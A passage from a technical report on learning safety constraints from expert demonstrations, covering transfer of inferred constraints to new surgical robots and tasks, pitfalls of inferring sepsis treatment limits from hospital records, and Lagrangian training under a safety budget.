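| Beuret's comparisons | Safe ones are enough | Choices between pairs | A budget from elsewhere |
| Beuret's polytope | Safe and unsafe | Safe or unsafe labels | The learned flat sides |
| Li and colleagues | Safe and unsafe | Choices and labels | The labels |
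| Latent safety filter | Safe and unsafe | Labels for images of failures | The classifier |
| AnySafe | Must include scenes like the failure | Similarity labels and an image to avoid | A calibrated threshold |
| OSIL | Mixed, plus known bad examples | A choice of bad recordings | A tuned penalty weight |

Among these methods, only Beuret's comparisons can therefore start from safe recordings alone. They also draw on surgeons' knowledge of what lies beyond the recordings. Letting people judge imagined behaviour is one way to get more of that knowledge. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues have a person act inside a learned simulator, and they collect reasons as well as preferences. A surgeon's explanation could show whether a choice was about tissue stress or speed. The surgeon could also reject a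 5-newton pull that nobody has ever performed, as long as the simulator makes the force clear enough.

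## Whether a learned constraint holds for new tasks and new robots

The main reason to infer a constraint instead of copying the expert is that the constraint can be reused. In their survey, Liu and colleagues write that learned constraints can "effectively generalize across multiple environments". Whether they do depends on what changes:

| What changes | Example | What must stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
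| The task | Lifting the tissue higher than in the recordings | What is dangerous, and which dangers are tempting |
| The dynamics | A robot that brakes more slowly, or stiffer tissue | The link between the measured quantities and the harm |
| The scene or patient | A vessel in another place, or inflamed tissue | The rule itself, with everything that shifts the limit among its inputs |
| The standard of performance | A robot that works faster than the surgeons | The limit, separated from the experts' habits |

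### New tasks bring new temptations

A new task is the mildest of these changes because the physical world stays the same. CoCoRL stayed safe on a driving task that nobody had demonstrated, and Kim and colleagues found that demonstrations of varied tasks rule out many inferred constraints that don't really exist.

A constraint can also be too loose for a new task, because a method that selects the smallest constraint forbids only actions that would have improved performance in the recorded task but that the demonstrator avoided. If pulling with 3 newtons was enough to open the view, pulling harder would not have helped, so the method infers no force limit. The learned constraint then will not stop the robot from pulling with 6 newtons when its next task is to lift a heavier organ.

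In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a hard constraint learned in one setting prevents violations in another, but only for actions that would earn more reward than the expert's in both settings. The guarantee does not cover actions that would do so only in the new task.

### The point of no return

Suppose a tool moves straight towards a vessel at 20 mm/s and can brake at 100 mm/s². Its stopping distance is

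v² / (2a) = 20² / (2 × 100) = 2 mm.

When the tool is 1 mm from the vessel, it has not touched anything, but a collision is already certain. An expert who never hits the vessel therefore never comes within 2 mm of it at this speed. The recordings contain neither collisions nor states that inevitably lead to one, so a program that searches for states the expert avoided will find both kinds.

In control theory, the failure set is the set of states in which the harm has already happened. The backward reachable tube contains those states and every state from which failure is unavoidable. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that constraint inference recovers the tube.

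They first show that an expert who must avoid the failure set has exactly the same best policies as one who must avoid the whole tube. Entering the tube leads to failure, so a safe expert stays out of it anyway. Safe demonstrations therefore cannot reveal which set the expert was required to avoid.

They then analyse an idealised learning method. A robot trains without any constraint, with enough randomness to visit every state occasionally, and a classifier learns to tell its states from the expert's. The best possible classifier gives each state s the cost

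ĉ(s) = log( ρ_robot(s) / ρ_expert(s) ),

where ρ measures how often the robot or the expert visits the state. The expert never enters the tube, so the cost there is infinite. Everywhere else it is finite, provided the expert visits every safe state at least occasionally. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to guarantee in practice, and note that pooling many tasks helps.

The experiments used two simulated cars that had to avoid a circular obstacle while a disturbance pushed them. The agile car could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 units, and the sluggish one by up to 0.7. Qadri and colleagues used Kim's multi-task method to learn a constraint for each car from about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They also computed the true tubes numerically from the known obstacle and dynamics. The learned constraints resembled these tubes but had errors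 where the demonstrations were sparse.

The agile car's tube was only slightly larger than the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that constraint inference has seemed to find the failure set because the field commonly uses agile robots.

### Moving the boundary to another robot

A replacement tool that brakes at only 50 mm/s² needs 4 mm to stop from 20 mm/s. If it starts braking at the boundary learned from the faster-braking tool, 2 mm from the vessel, it will hit the vessel at about 14 mm/s.

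The same boundary is safe if the planner knows how slowly the new tool brakes and treats the old tube as a region the tool must never enter. The planner will then start braking at 4 mm, because braking later would carry the tool into the tube. Qadri and colleagues analyse this use of the boundary, and the problems they find are excessive caution and tasks with no solution.

Both problems can arise when the constraint is learned from the slow-braking tool and the robot uses the fast-braking one. At 20 mm/s, the boundary is then 4 mm from the vessel, although 2 mm would be enough. If a task starts 3 mm from the vessel at this speed, the planner finds no permitted solution, even though the tool could stop in time.

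Moving a constraint from a moderately agile robot to a sluggish one does not cause excessive caution under Qadri and colleagues' definitions, although they also expect it in this case. If the sluggish robot can stay safe forever from some state, it can do so without entering its own tube. The more agile robot's tube lies entirely inside the sluggish robot's tube, so avoiding the agile robot's tube rules out nothing that the sluggish robot could safely do. For example, the slow-braking tool starts braking at exactly the 4 mm it needs.

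Stiffer tissue is also a change in dynamics, and under it a limit on force and a limit on stretch lead to different behavior. On tissue twice as stiff, a robot that learned a stretch limit would double the force, while one that learned a force limit would halve the stretch. We cannot tell which limit is safe from recordings on tissue of a single stiffness.

Recordings from several kinds of tissue might help. Qadri and colleagues propose something similar for robots, though they have not tested it: learn a constraint under each of several dynamics, then forbid only the states that all of these constraints forbid. Combining the constraints learned from the two tools this way gives a boundary of 2 mm at 20 mm/s, and adding tools that brake harder would move the boundary closer to the vessel. But if any one of the learned constraints omits a danger, the combined constraint will omit it too.

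### What demonstrations determine

Even unlimited demonstrations may not contain enough information to predict behaviour in a new setting. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) works out what demonstrations do determine. It assumes that the safety costs and budgets are known and the reward is unknown, which is the reverse of the usual problem in this report. The results are still useful because an expert's behaviour depends on both the reward and the constraint.

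They find two kinds of change to the reward that leave the expert's behaviour the same. One is potential shaping, which replaces the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + η(s) − γ E[η(s′)],

where η assigns any number to each state, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The robot receives a bonus for being in a state but has already paid for it, on average, in the step before. Over a whole run, only the bonus for the starting state remains, as with the corrected SOFA reward.

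The cancellation depends on the dynamics. Suppose an action leads to a state with a bonus of 10 half the time, and γ is 0.9. The shaped reward then subtracts 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 for that action. On a new robot that reaches the state 90% of the time, the correct amount to subtract would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. The old reward still subtracts only 4.5, so the action looks better than it is by 3.6.

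The other kind of change appears when the expert uses up the whole safety budget. Suppose a surgeon chooses between a gentle grip with a reward of 0 and a firm grip with a reward of 2, and may use the firm grip at most 75% of the time. In the maximum entropy model with β = 1, the surgeon would use the firm grip 88% of the time without the limit, and uses it exactly 75% of the time with it. Any reward advantage above 1.1 leads to the same behaviour, so we cannot tell from the recordings that the true advantage is 2.

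A program that ignores the limit would infer an advantage of 1.1, which also gives 75%, so it would reproduce the surgeon's behaviour while the limit is in place. If the hospital lifted the limit, the surgeon would move to 88% but the robot would stay at 75%.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, under their assumptions, a learned reward leads to the right policies for every nearby change in dynamics and every possible budget only if the demonstrations determine the reward up to an added constant. When the reward can be any function and there is more than one state, demonstrations can never do this, because shaping leaves one number per state undetermined.

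The remedy is to restrict the possible rewards in advance. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which form the columns of a matrix Φ. Let Ξ be the matrix whose columns generate all the shaping terms and safety costs. The demonstrations determine the reward exactly if

rank[Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ.

No combination of the features may match a combination of shaping terms and safety costs. Engineers who know the original dynamics can check this before collecting any recordings, but this check cannot show whether they chose the right features.

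These results assume perfect knowledge of the expert's policy. For finite data, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a sufficient number of demonstrations. With 10 features between −1 and 1, about 19,000 demonstrations are enough to keep the error in the average reward per step to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, but the guarantee covers only the original setting.

### Do constraints need their own inference?

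Researchers disagree about whether inferring constraints requires more complicated methods than inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In the grip example, the firm grip earns 2, but the surgeon behaves as if it earned 1.1, so a penalty of 0.9 would explain the behaviour just as well as a limit. If a penalty is enough, IRL can find it, and the more complicated methods may be unnecessary.

Constraint inference usually involves three nested searches, as in Kim's game: for a safety cost c, its multiplier λ and a policy. Hugessen and colleagues argue that the search for λ can be skipped if every non-negative multiple of an allowed cost function is also allowed. Only the product λc affects the policy, so the program can search for λc directly, which is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with the known reward held fixed. The argument does not apply to a network whose output must lie between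 0 and 1, as in Malik's method, because multiplying a cost by 10 could take it out of that range.

Hugessen and colleagues compared the two approaches on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay on one side of a boundary. They repeated each test five times and measured the share of runs with a violation and the reward earned before the first violation. Plain IRL had fewer violations than an existing implementation of Malik's method, and the difference was statistically significant on three of four summary measures. Its reward was also generally higher, but that difference was not always significant.

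They then modified IRL by penalising the network for giving the expert's steps a high cost, estimating future reward and future safety cost with separate networks, and periodically resetting the last layer of some networks. This version earned significantly more reward than Malik's method on all four measures and had significantly fewer violations on three. Of the three changes, the penalty helped most.

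Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is weakened by using a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the one used for Malik's method, which performed poorly when they ran it with their own algorithm. Results also varied a lot between repetitions. They conclude that IRL can compete with constraint inference, not that it is always better. None of their tests changed the task or the robot after learning.

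Yue and colleagues did make such changes. They compared constraint inference with what they call inverse reward correction, which learns a term to add to the known reward so that the expert's behaviour becomes optimal. For learning in a single setting, they prove a sufficient number of samples for each method. The number for constraint inference is larger by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², which is 11 when γ is 0.7 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99. Both sample counts are upper limits on what the methods need, so constraint inference may not always need more data, but reward correction did learn faster in the experiments.

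The result reversed after a transfer to new grids. Yue and colleagues used four seven-by-seven grids with forbidden cells. In the original grids, reaching the goal earned 1 point and the robot moved at random 5% of the time. In the new ones, the goal was worth between 2 and 15 points and the robot moved at random 10% of the time. The corrected rewards led to unsafe policies in the new grids, while the safety costs of policies trained with the inferred constraints fell to zero.

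In another test on one of the grids, only the value of the goal changed, and the constraint was soft:

| Value of the goal after transfer | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correction | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Inferred constraint | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

They also tested the robot HalfCheetah, which had to stay in front of a boundary. After training, they raised all rewards by 10% and added noise to the robot's observations. Reward correction had reached zero violations sooner than constraint inference in the original setting, but it failed to prevent violations in the new one, where the inferred constraint transferred better.

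These failures fit the earlier point that a larger reward can outweigh a fixed penalty. If the reward for the firm grip is 3 in a new task, a robot with the old penalty of 0.9 uses that grip 89% of the time, which exceeds the 75% limit.

Hugessen and colleagues instead propose using the learned function as a safety cost in the new task, with a new multiplier, rather than keeping the penalty fixed. In the recordings, the surgeon's average cost was 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. If the hospital makes this the budget, the robot can use the firm grip at most 0.675/0.9 = 75% of the time, however high the reward for using it.

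The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. Hugessen and colleagues show that plain IRL can be good enough for learning the function, while Yue and colleagues show that using that function as a fixed penalty in a new task is risky. The transfer experiments changed both the learning method and how the learned function was used, because the function learned by IRL served as a penalty and the one learned by constraint inference served as a constraint. Neither paper tests learning the function by IRL and then imposing it as a constraint in a new setting.

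That combination would work best if the learned function were zero wherever the expert was safe, but a neural network will usually give safe states small positive values too. A budget of zero would then forbid almost everything, so somebody has to choose a positive budget.

With a positive cost budget, even an explicitly inferred constraint can fail under new dynamics. Yue and colleagues give an example, simplified here by leaving out the discount factor. Entering a certain cell has a true cost of 1 and the budget is 0.8, so the expert takes a detour. An inferred cost of 0.85 would explain the detour equally well. Suppose a new robot that heads for the cell enters it only 90% of the time. The true average cost is 0.9, which is still over the budget, but the inferred average is 0.765, so the robot takes the forbidden route.

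A hard constraint avoids this problem, because any positive cost exceeds a budget of zero. This is another reason to prefer a hard constraint for a limit that protects an organ from tearing, if the robot can reliably meet it.

Yue and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much reward a robot can lose after a transfer because its inferred constraint is inaccurate. The loss is small if the old and new dynamics are similar and the inferred constraint already works well with the new reward under the old dynamics. However, the formula for the limit divides by a number that can be extremely small. With γ = 0.99 and a reward scale equal to the weight on randomness, that number includes a factor of about 10⁻⁸⁷. For long tasks, the limit is therefore too large to be a useful estimate of the loss, although the formula still shows which factors matter for a transfer.

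### New scenes and new patients

A constraint defined by positions in one scene does not carry over to a scene with a different layout. If a robot learns to avoid the coordinates of a blood vessel in one patient, avoiding those coordinates will not protect the vessel in the next patient, where it lies somewhere else. A minimum distance from the nearest vessel could carry over, as long as the robot can find the vessel.

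The limit may also depend on the scene. Liu and colleagues give the example of a car merging onto a motorway, where a short gap between cars is acceptable in good weather and slow, dense traffic, but the gap has to be longer in bad weather and fast, sparse traffic. A program can learn this rule only if its inputs include the weather and the speed and density of the traffic; otherwise it has to use one gap for all conditions.

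A learned force limit can be too loose for some patients if the recordings leave out a condition that affects how much force is safe. Suppose surgeons pull healthy tissue with up to 3 newtons and inflamed tissue with up to 1.5, but the recordings do not include the state of the tissue. A program that pools the recordings will learn a limit of 3 newtons for all tissue, which is twice what any surgeon used on inflamed tissue. Adding more patients can make this worse, because the toughest tissue in the collection sets the limit for everyone.

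Even with the right inputs, the recordings have to include the relevant patients. If 1 patient in 20 has unusually fragile tissue, 30 recordings from different patients have about a 21% chance of including no such patient. The program would then have to estimate the limit for fragile tissue from patients who do not have it.

The transfer experiments do not test this kind of change. Yue and colleagues changed the rewards and dynamics of their grids, but the robot did not have to find forbidden cells in new places. They ran their tests entirely in simulation, as did Qadri and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues when they tested CF-KKT in October 2026. These results are evidence about the mathematics of transfer, but they cannot show whether a force limit learned from one group of patients is safe for another.

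### Doing better than the expert

Hugessen and colleagues want to replace controllers that are safe but inefficient. One example is power networks, where people closely supervise automatic systems. The new controller should respect the same unwritten safety rules and perform better.

This conflicts with the assumption that the expert is optimal, which Yue and colleagues also make. A program that strictly applies this assumption will forbid every improvement on the expert's behavior, including harmless ones.

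Hugessen and colleagues tested a different kind of imperfect HalfCheetah recordings, in which between 20% and 80% of the runs broke the safety rule. Their method still kept violations close to zero, about as well as Malik's. It earned more reward on average, although the difference was statistically significant only with 20% unsafe runs. This suggests that the method can tolerate some unsafe demonstrations, though it does not show that the method can improve on an expert who is always safe but slow.

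One way to let a robot improve on the demonstrations is to restrict what the constraint can depend on. Suppose surgeons always wait two seconds between grasping tissue and pulling it. A robot that skips the wait but uses the same forces finishes sooner. A constraint that depends only on the current force can't forbid pulling early without also forbidding forces the surgeons used. If the constraint can also depend on the time since the grasp, the program may learn one that forbids pulling early.

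But the wait may have a purpose, such as giving an assistant time to clear the view or letting the tissue relax. A cost function based only on force would then miss a real constraint. The recordings look the same whether or not the wait has a purpose, so the engineers would have to ask the surgeons why they wait, or test early pulls on model tissue.

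## Inferring treatment limits from hospital records

A surgical team can test an early pull on model tissue, but intensive care doctors have no similar substitute for a patient with sepsis, in which an infection makes organs fail. A program therefore has to learn offline, meaning entirely from past records, without trying any treatment itself.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, describe a typical set-up. They divided the records of 19,275 intensive care patients with sepsis into four-hour intervals. In each interval, doctors chose how much fluid to give and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Five dose levels for each give 25 possible choices. Each patient's stay, about 13 intervals on average, serves as one demonstration. From such demonstrations, engineers hope to recover constraints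 such as a maximum vasopressor dose or a maximum change in dose from one interval to the next.

The Constraint Transformer (CT), introduced in 2024, adapts inverse constrained reinforcement learning to hospital records. Unlike most methods of this kind, it does not evaluate each state in isolation or need a simulator where a robot can practise.

### Limits that depend on the patient's history

Suppose a doctor gives a vasopressor at 0.3 micrograms per kilogram per minute. This is a small increase if the patient was already receiving 0.25, but a sixfold jump if the patient was receiving 0.05. A safety cost that depends only on the patient's current measurements and dose would be the same in both cases. Engineers could add the previous dose to the state, but another rule might depend on other history, such as all the fluid given since admission, and they would have to anticipate every such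 rule.

CT instead gives the constraint network a stretch of the patient's history. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. For each time step, a transformer scores how relevant each step in the history is, then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 give the first step 79% of the weight and the other two about 11% each. This weighting, called attention, is causal in CT, meaning that it excludes later steps, so the cost of a dose cannot depend on what happened to the patient afterwards.

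A further layer weights the costs themselves, so that a few critical moments can dominate the total. If one of six intervals has a cost of 0.9 and the other five have a cost of 0.1 each, the plain average is only 0.23, despite the dangerous interval. Giving that interval 75% of the weight and the others 5% each raises the average to 0.7.

The drawback of a longer history is that it allows more explanations for the same behaviour. If doctors usually raise doses after the morning round, a network that can infer the time of day might learn that raising them at night is forbidden.

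### Imagined overdoses

To learn what the doctors avoided, CT needs examples of what they might otherwise have done, so it trains a generative world model on the records and uses it to simulate unsafe treatment sequences. The constraint network learns to give these a higher cost than the doctors' own sequences. An offline learning method then looks for a treatment policy with a high reward and a low learned cost.

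This works only if the world model accurately predicts the effects of an overdose, which are hard to learn from hospital records. Doctors raise the vasopressor dose because blood pressure is falling, so a model can wrongly learn that the drug lowers blood pressure. Xu, Konz and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models*, cite an experiment by Park and colleagues with 81 models trained on sepsis records. Replacing the recorded doses with zeros, or shuffling them at random, left the models' prediction errors essentially unchanged, so the models had learned almost nothing about what the drugs do.

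If CT's world model has the same defect, a simulated overdose looks like an ordinary hospital stay except for the large recorded dose. The constraint network could still learn that doctors don't give such doses, but not whether those doses cause harm.

Xu and colleagues propose a partial remedy called PhysioWorld. It makes each prediction twice, once with the recorded doses and once with those doses set to zero, and treats the difference as the drugs' effect. If the effect has the wrong direction according to a list of 70 pharmacological rules, PhysioWorld removes it. When dosing practices or patients differed from those in the training data, its errors were 8 to 12% lower than those of the best competing method. Reversing the rules made it less accurate than having no rules, so the improvement came from the pharmacology in the rules. But the rules constrain only the direction of an effect,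 and a dose limit depends on its size, which PhysioWorld still has to learn from the records.

### Evidence for CT, and the return to written rules

In tests on intensive care records, CT's policies had lower estimated mortality and were less likely to recommend unsafe treatment. The second result is easier to trust because checking it only requires looking at the recommendations. But someone has to define "unsafe" doses first, so the result only shows that CT can respect limits people could already write down.

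Some later methods use limits written by hand. Yan's *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* combines a safety cost based on medical knowledge with a restriction to treatments that the data support. Yan reports a 78% reduction in estimated mortality compared with clinicians on a sepsis dataset. Among the patients Gottesman and colleagues studied, 21% died, and a reduction of that size would bring mortality below 5%. An estimate this favourable is more likely to result from a problem with the evaluation than from a breakthrough in treating sepsis.

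*Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) takes its constraints from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international guideline. One rule forbids high-dose vasopressors before the patient has had enough fluid. The experiment used two descriptions of the patient's state, a basic one and a richer one:

| Treatment policy | Guideline violations |
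|---|---|
| Clinicians | 7.9% |
| Learned without constraints, basic state | 18.2% |
| Learned without constraints, richer state | 13.1% |
| Learned with constraints, basic state | 7.8% |
| Learned with constraints, richer state | 5.3% |

The clinicians' own violation rate of 7.9% makes it hard to infer the guideline from their behaviour. A method that looks for hard constraints would fail to find the rules, because the demonstrations break them. Some violations may be mistakes and others sensible exceptions, for instance when a patient's heart cannot cope with more fluid. A written rule at least makes it possible to find these cases and ask about them.

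### Doctors with different aims

Doctors may also share a limit but have different aims. One may give less fluid to protect the lungs, while another gives more to keep the vasopressor dose down. A method that fits a single aim to all of them could misclassify a preference as a limit.

Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (MOCI), the method that Shah and colleagues tested on a grid with grass, rocks and water, tries to separate the two. It doesn't need to know the experts' rewards or which expert made which recording, but somebody has to tell it how many types of expert there are. It then repeats three steps:

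- It estimates which type of expert produced each recording. If two types are equally common, and a recording has a probability of 0.06 under one and 0.02 under the other, it belongs to the first type with a probability of 75%.
- It adjusts each type's reward to fit the recordings, weighted by these probabilities.
- It forbids unvisited states one at a time, in the same way as Scobee and Sastry's method.

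Shah and colleagues suggest cancer treatment as a future use, because patients share limits on toxicity but differ in how they weigh longer survival against side effects. All their tests used simulated grids of at most ten by ten cells, and none used clinical data.

On a five-by-five grid, MOCI's mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for an earlier maximum likelihood method and 0.36 for the method of Malik and colleagues. Sorting the experts into types explains little of this advantage. When Shah and colleagues ran MOCI with all the experts treated as one type, its error was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 for two types, and this difference is smaller than the variation between repetitions, which exceeded 0.03. The advantage may come mainly from learning the reward.

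A bigger obstacle in a hospital is that MOCI can forbid only actions that never appear in the records. If one stay in a thousand includes a dose above the true limit, the chance that 19,275 stays include none is about four in a billion. With large collections of records, MOCI would therefore miss nearly every limit unless somebody first removed the unsafe records.

### Death and survival as labels

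One way to remove unsafe records is to keep only those of patients who survived, which *Reinforced Sequential Decision-Making for Sepsis Treatment* (2024) describes as the practice in behaviour cloning. Its own method also uses the records of patients who died, training the policy to move away from the actions in them. Both methods label every decision in a stay with the outcome of the whole stay.

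Suppose 200 patients receive a dangerous dose. Of these, 20% would have died without it, and the dose kills 5% of the rest. Then 152 patients survive, and their records look like 152 demonstrations that the dose is safe. Of the 48 who die, 40 would have died without the dose, so most of the deaths are not evidence that the dose is dangerous.

The problem gets worse when sicker patients receive higher doses, which is known as confounding by severity. In this made-up example, the high dose saves lives in both groups:

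| Patients | Deaths on low dose | Deaths on high dose |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately ill | 90 of 900 (10%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |
| Severely ill | 60 of 100 (60%) | 450 of 900 (50%) |
| All | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 458 of 1,000 (46%) |

Across all patients, the high dose appears to triple the death rate because most of those who got it were severely ill. A program that learned a safety cost by comparing survivors with non-survivors would mark the high dose as dangerous, and the resulting limit would harm the sickest patients most.

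Gottesman and colleagues saw a similar error in practice. Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the worst organ failure. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated an option doctors rarely tried as potentially better.

Comparing patients of equal severity solves the problem in the table only because the table records severity. In a real hospital, a doctor may raise a dose because the patient looks grey, and nobody records the patient's colour in the database. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can confirm that the records contain every such factor.

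Severity can also distort the reward. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied drugs that prevent blood clots in 44,894 Korean stroke patients, with a reward based mainly on disability after three months. In the most favourable analysis, a learned policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). But disability depends heavily on the initial severity of the stroke. After Rhee subtracted the outcomes predicted from patients' condition at admission, the advantage fell to 0.0025, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The subtraction may have removed some real benefit, but Rhee conservatively estimates that it removed no more than 27%.

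If a treatment only seemed better in hospital records because healthier patients received it, doctors who avoided it did not pass up a better option, so their choice gives no basis for inferring a limit on treatment.

### Choosing which records to trust

More careful ways of selecting records replace the assumption that survival indicates good treatment with a different one. *An Offline Time-aware Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Evolving Reward Functions* (2023) selects patients whom treatment seems to have rescued. It trains 100 neural networks to predict septic shock, a severe form of sepsis, from the data before the first treatment. It keeps patients who never develop shock even though more than 80% of the networks predict it. This left 195 trajectories as expert demonstrations.

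The method assumes that treatment prevented shock in the patients who were predicted to have it but did not, but some of those predictions will have been wrong. Suppose the networks predict shock in 1,000 patients, of whom 900 would have it without treatment, and treatment prevents it in 90 of those 900. The method then keeps 190 patients, including 100 who would not have gone into shock even without treatment. Agreement among the networks does not rule out such cases, because they may all make the same error from the same early signs.

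In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) compare doctors' decisions with their peers' instead of judging them by outcomes. They infer a reward from all the records, remove the records that deviate strongly from the consensus, and infer the reward again. This avoids blaming a doctor for a death that nobody could prevent. However, it assumes the majority is right, and an unusual patient may need unusual treatment. Bovenzi and colleagues found that the benefit of removing records varied by disease, and that the removal affected some demographic groups differently. A dose limit learned from the remaining records could be too strict for the patients whose records were removed.

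Another option is to compare hospital stays with one another, which avoids assuming that every recorded decision was optimal. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) draws its comparisons from clinicians' written notes. The notes may include reasons for decisions that don't appear in the measurements. But they also describe how the patient fared, so a program could easily learn to prefer the stays of patients who were less ill.

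### How few records match a new rule

Suppose a program has learned a treatment policy that respects an inferred limit. The direct way to judge the policy from old records is to find patients whose doctors happened to do what it recommends and see how those patients fared. Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, does this by weighting each record. If the policy recommends exactly one treatment in each state, a record counts only if the doctors made the recommended choice at every step.

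If the policy agrees with the doctors 70% of the time, and each step is independent, the share of matching records after 13 steps is 0.7^13, or about 1%. Out of 1,000 patients, the expected number of matches is:

| Agreement at each step | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 13 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 590 | 254 |
| 70% | 700 | 168 | 10 |
| 50% | 500 | 31 | 0.1 |

Ten patients are far too few to estimate a death rate reliably. If two of them die, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%.

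Gottesman and colleagues found that, of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had treatment that matched the learned policy throughout. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167. Patients who matched the learned policy stayed for 3.7 intervals on average, compared with 13 overall. With one estimator, never treating anyone appeared to be the best policy, because the only patients who matched it were well enough to need neither drug nor fluid.

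A single dose limit changes fewer of the doctors' decisions than a whole policy would, so more patient records match it. If the limit changes 2% of decisions, about 77% of 13-step records still match it at every step, but most of these belong to patients whose doses never came near the limit. Judging the limit requires knowing how it would have affected patients whose doctors exceeded it, and their records show only what happened at the higher dose.

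Some researchers use a simpler check, plotting mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the program recommended. If mortality is lowest where the difference is zero, following the program seems to save lives. Gottesman and colleagues got the expected U shape for their learned policy, but they also got it for random doses and for no treatment. Most doses are small and only the sickest patients get very large ones, so patients whose doses are far from almost any recommendation are mainly the very sick. The evidence for CT includes such plots, but they cannot show that its limits reduce mortality.

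### Filling the gaps with a model

Researchers can instead build a model of patients from the records and test the policy on that. ICU-Sepsis, a widely used benchmark, has 713 patient states and 25 treatments, or 17,825 combinations. The records contain enough cases to estimate what happens next for only 2,238 of them. For the rest, the benchmark by default gives the rare treatment the average effect of the common ones in the same state.

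Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) show in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* how much depends on this assumption. Under it, 78.0% of patients survive if a program picks treatments at random, compared with 78.2% under the doctors' policy. If every rare treatment is instead assumed to be fatal, survival falls to 0.8% for random treatment and 41.6% for the doctors' policy. Of the comparisons in which at least one policy uses rare treatments, only 6.6% give the same result whatever those treatments do.

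Alif and colleagues also prove that, under either assumption, a program does no worse by choosing only common treatments. The benchmark therefore cannot show the harm from a learned limit that forbids a rare treatment some patients need.

Dividing records into four-hour intervals, as CT does, adds another error. Suppose a vasopressor runs at 0.1, jumps to 0.5 for one hour and returns to 0.1. The four-hour average is 0.2, so the data show a doubling instead of a fivefold jump. A limit learned from such averages on how suddenly the dose can change does not apply to the actual rate of the bedside pump.

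Grouping patient records into time intervals can make a cause look like an effect. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, examined cases where a glucose reading prompted a change in insulin. When both fell within the same interval, the processed data put the insulin change before the reading more than 70% of the time.

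Frost and colleagues then trained programs to control insulin in 30 simulated patients with diabetes. When the data were grouped into four-hour intervals, every program did worse than the policy that had generated its training data. Evaluation on these processed records had predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the programs achieved. The predictions were reasonably accurate when the data kept their original timings, so part of the problem can be avoided. Such errors are unlikely to be noticed without a trial, and only three of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed had tested their programs prospectively on patients.

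## Making a surgical robot obey a learned constraint

Engineers can make a robot obey an inferred constraint in two ways. They can train its policy to keep the safety cost, averaged over whole operations, within a limit. They can also add a filter that checks each command the policy proposes and corrects unsafe ones before they reach the motors.

### Training under a budget

The usual training method, named after Joseph-Louis Lagrange, turns the budget into a penalty with an adjustable price. The program searches for the policy π that maximises

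G(π) − λ (J(π) − ξ),

where G(π) is the average total reward, J(π) the average total safety cost, ξ the budget and λ the price, known as the multiplier. After each round of training, the program changes the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J(π) − ξ)).

Here η is a small step size. The price rises while the policy exceeds the budget and falls while it has budget to spare.

In the tissue example, let the safety cost be the number of seconds spent pulling above 3 newtons, with a budget of 2 seconds per operation and a step size of 0.05. Suppose each second of hard pulling shortens the operation by 1.15 seconds, and the robot can pull hard for at most 12 seconds. When λ is 0, it pulls hard for all 12, so λ rises by 0.05 × (12 − 2) = 0.5 per round. At 1.5 the penalty outweighs the time saved, and the robot stops pulling hard. After that, λ falls by 0.1 per round until it reaches 1.1, when the time saved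 outweighs the penalty and the robot pulls hard again.

From then on, training repeats a six-round cycle, with 12 seconds of hard pulling in one round and none in the other five. The average is exactly 2 seconds, but an engineer who stops training in the wrong round gets a policy that pulls hard for 12 seconds. Training swings less than this on most real tasks, because each extra second of hard pulling saves less time than the last, but someone still has to check the finished policy.

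A fixed penalty can be too small for a new task, whereas an adjustable penalty weight, λ, keeps rising until it is large enough. But each new task requires more training, and λ rises only after the robot has exceeded its safety budget, so this training belongs in a simulator. Another problem is that λ can only rise if the budget is zero, because safety costs are never negative here.

Meeting the budget does not rule out the rare catastrophes that worry Beuret. Suppose an ordinary operation has a safety cost of 0.5, a torn organ has a cost of 400, and the budget is 1. If the robot tears an organ in one operation out of 1,000, then

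average safety cost = 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 400 ≈ 0.9, which is within the budget,

torn organs in 10,000 operations = 0.001 × 10,000 = 10.

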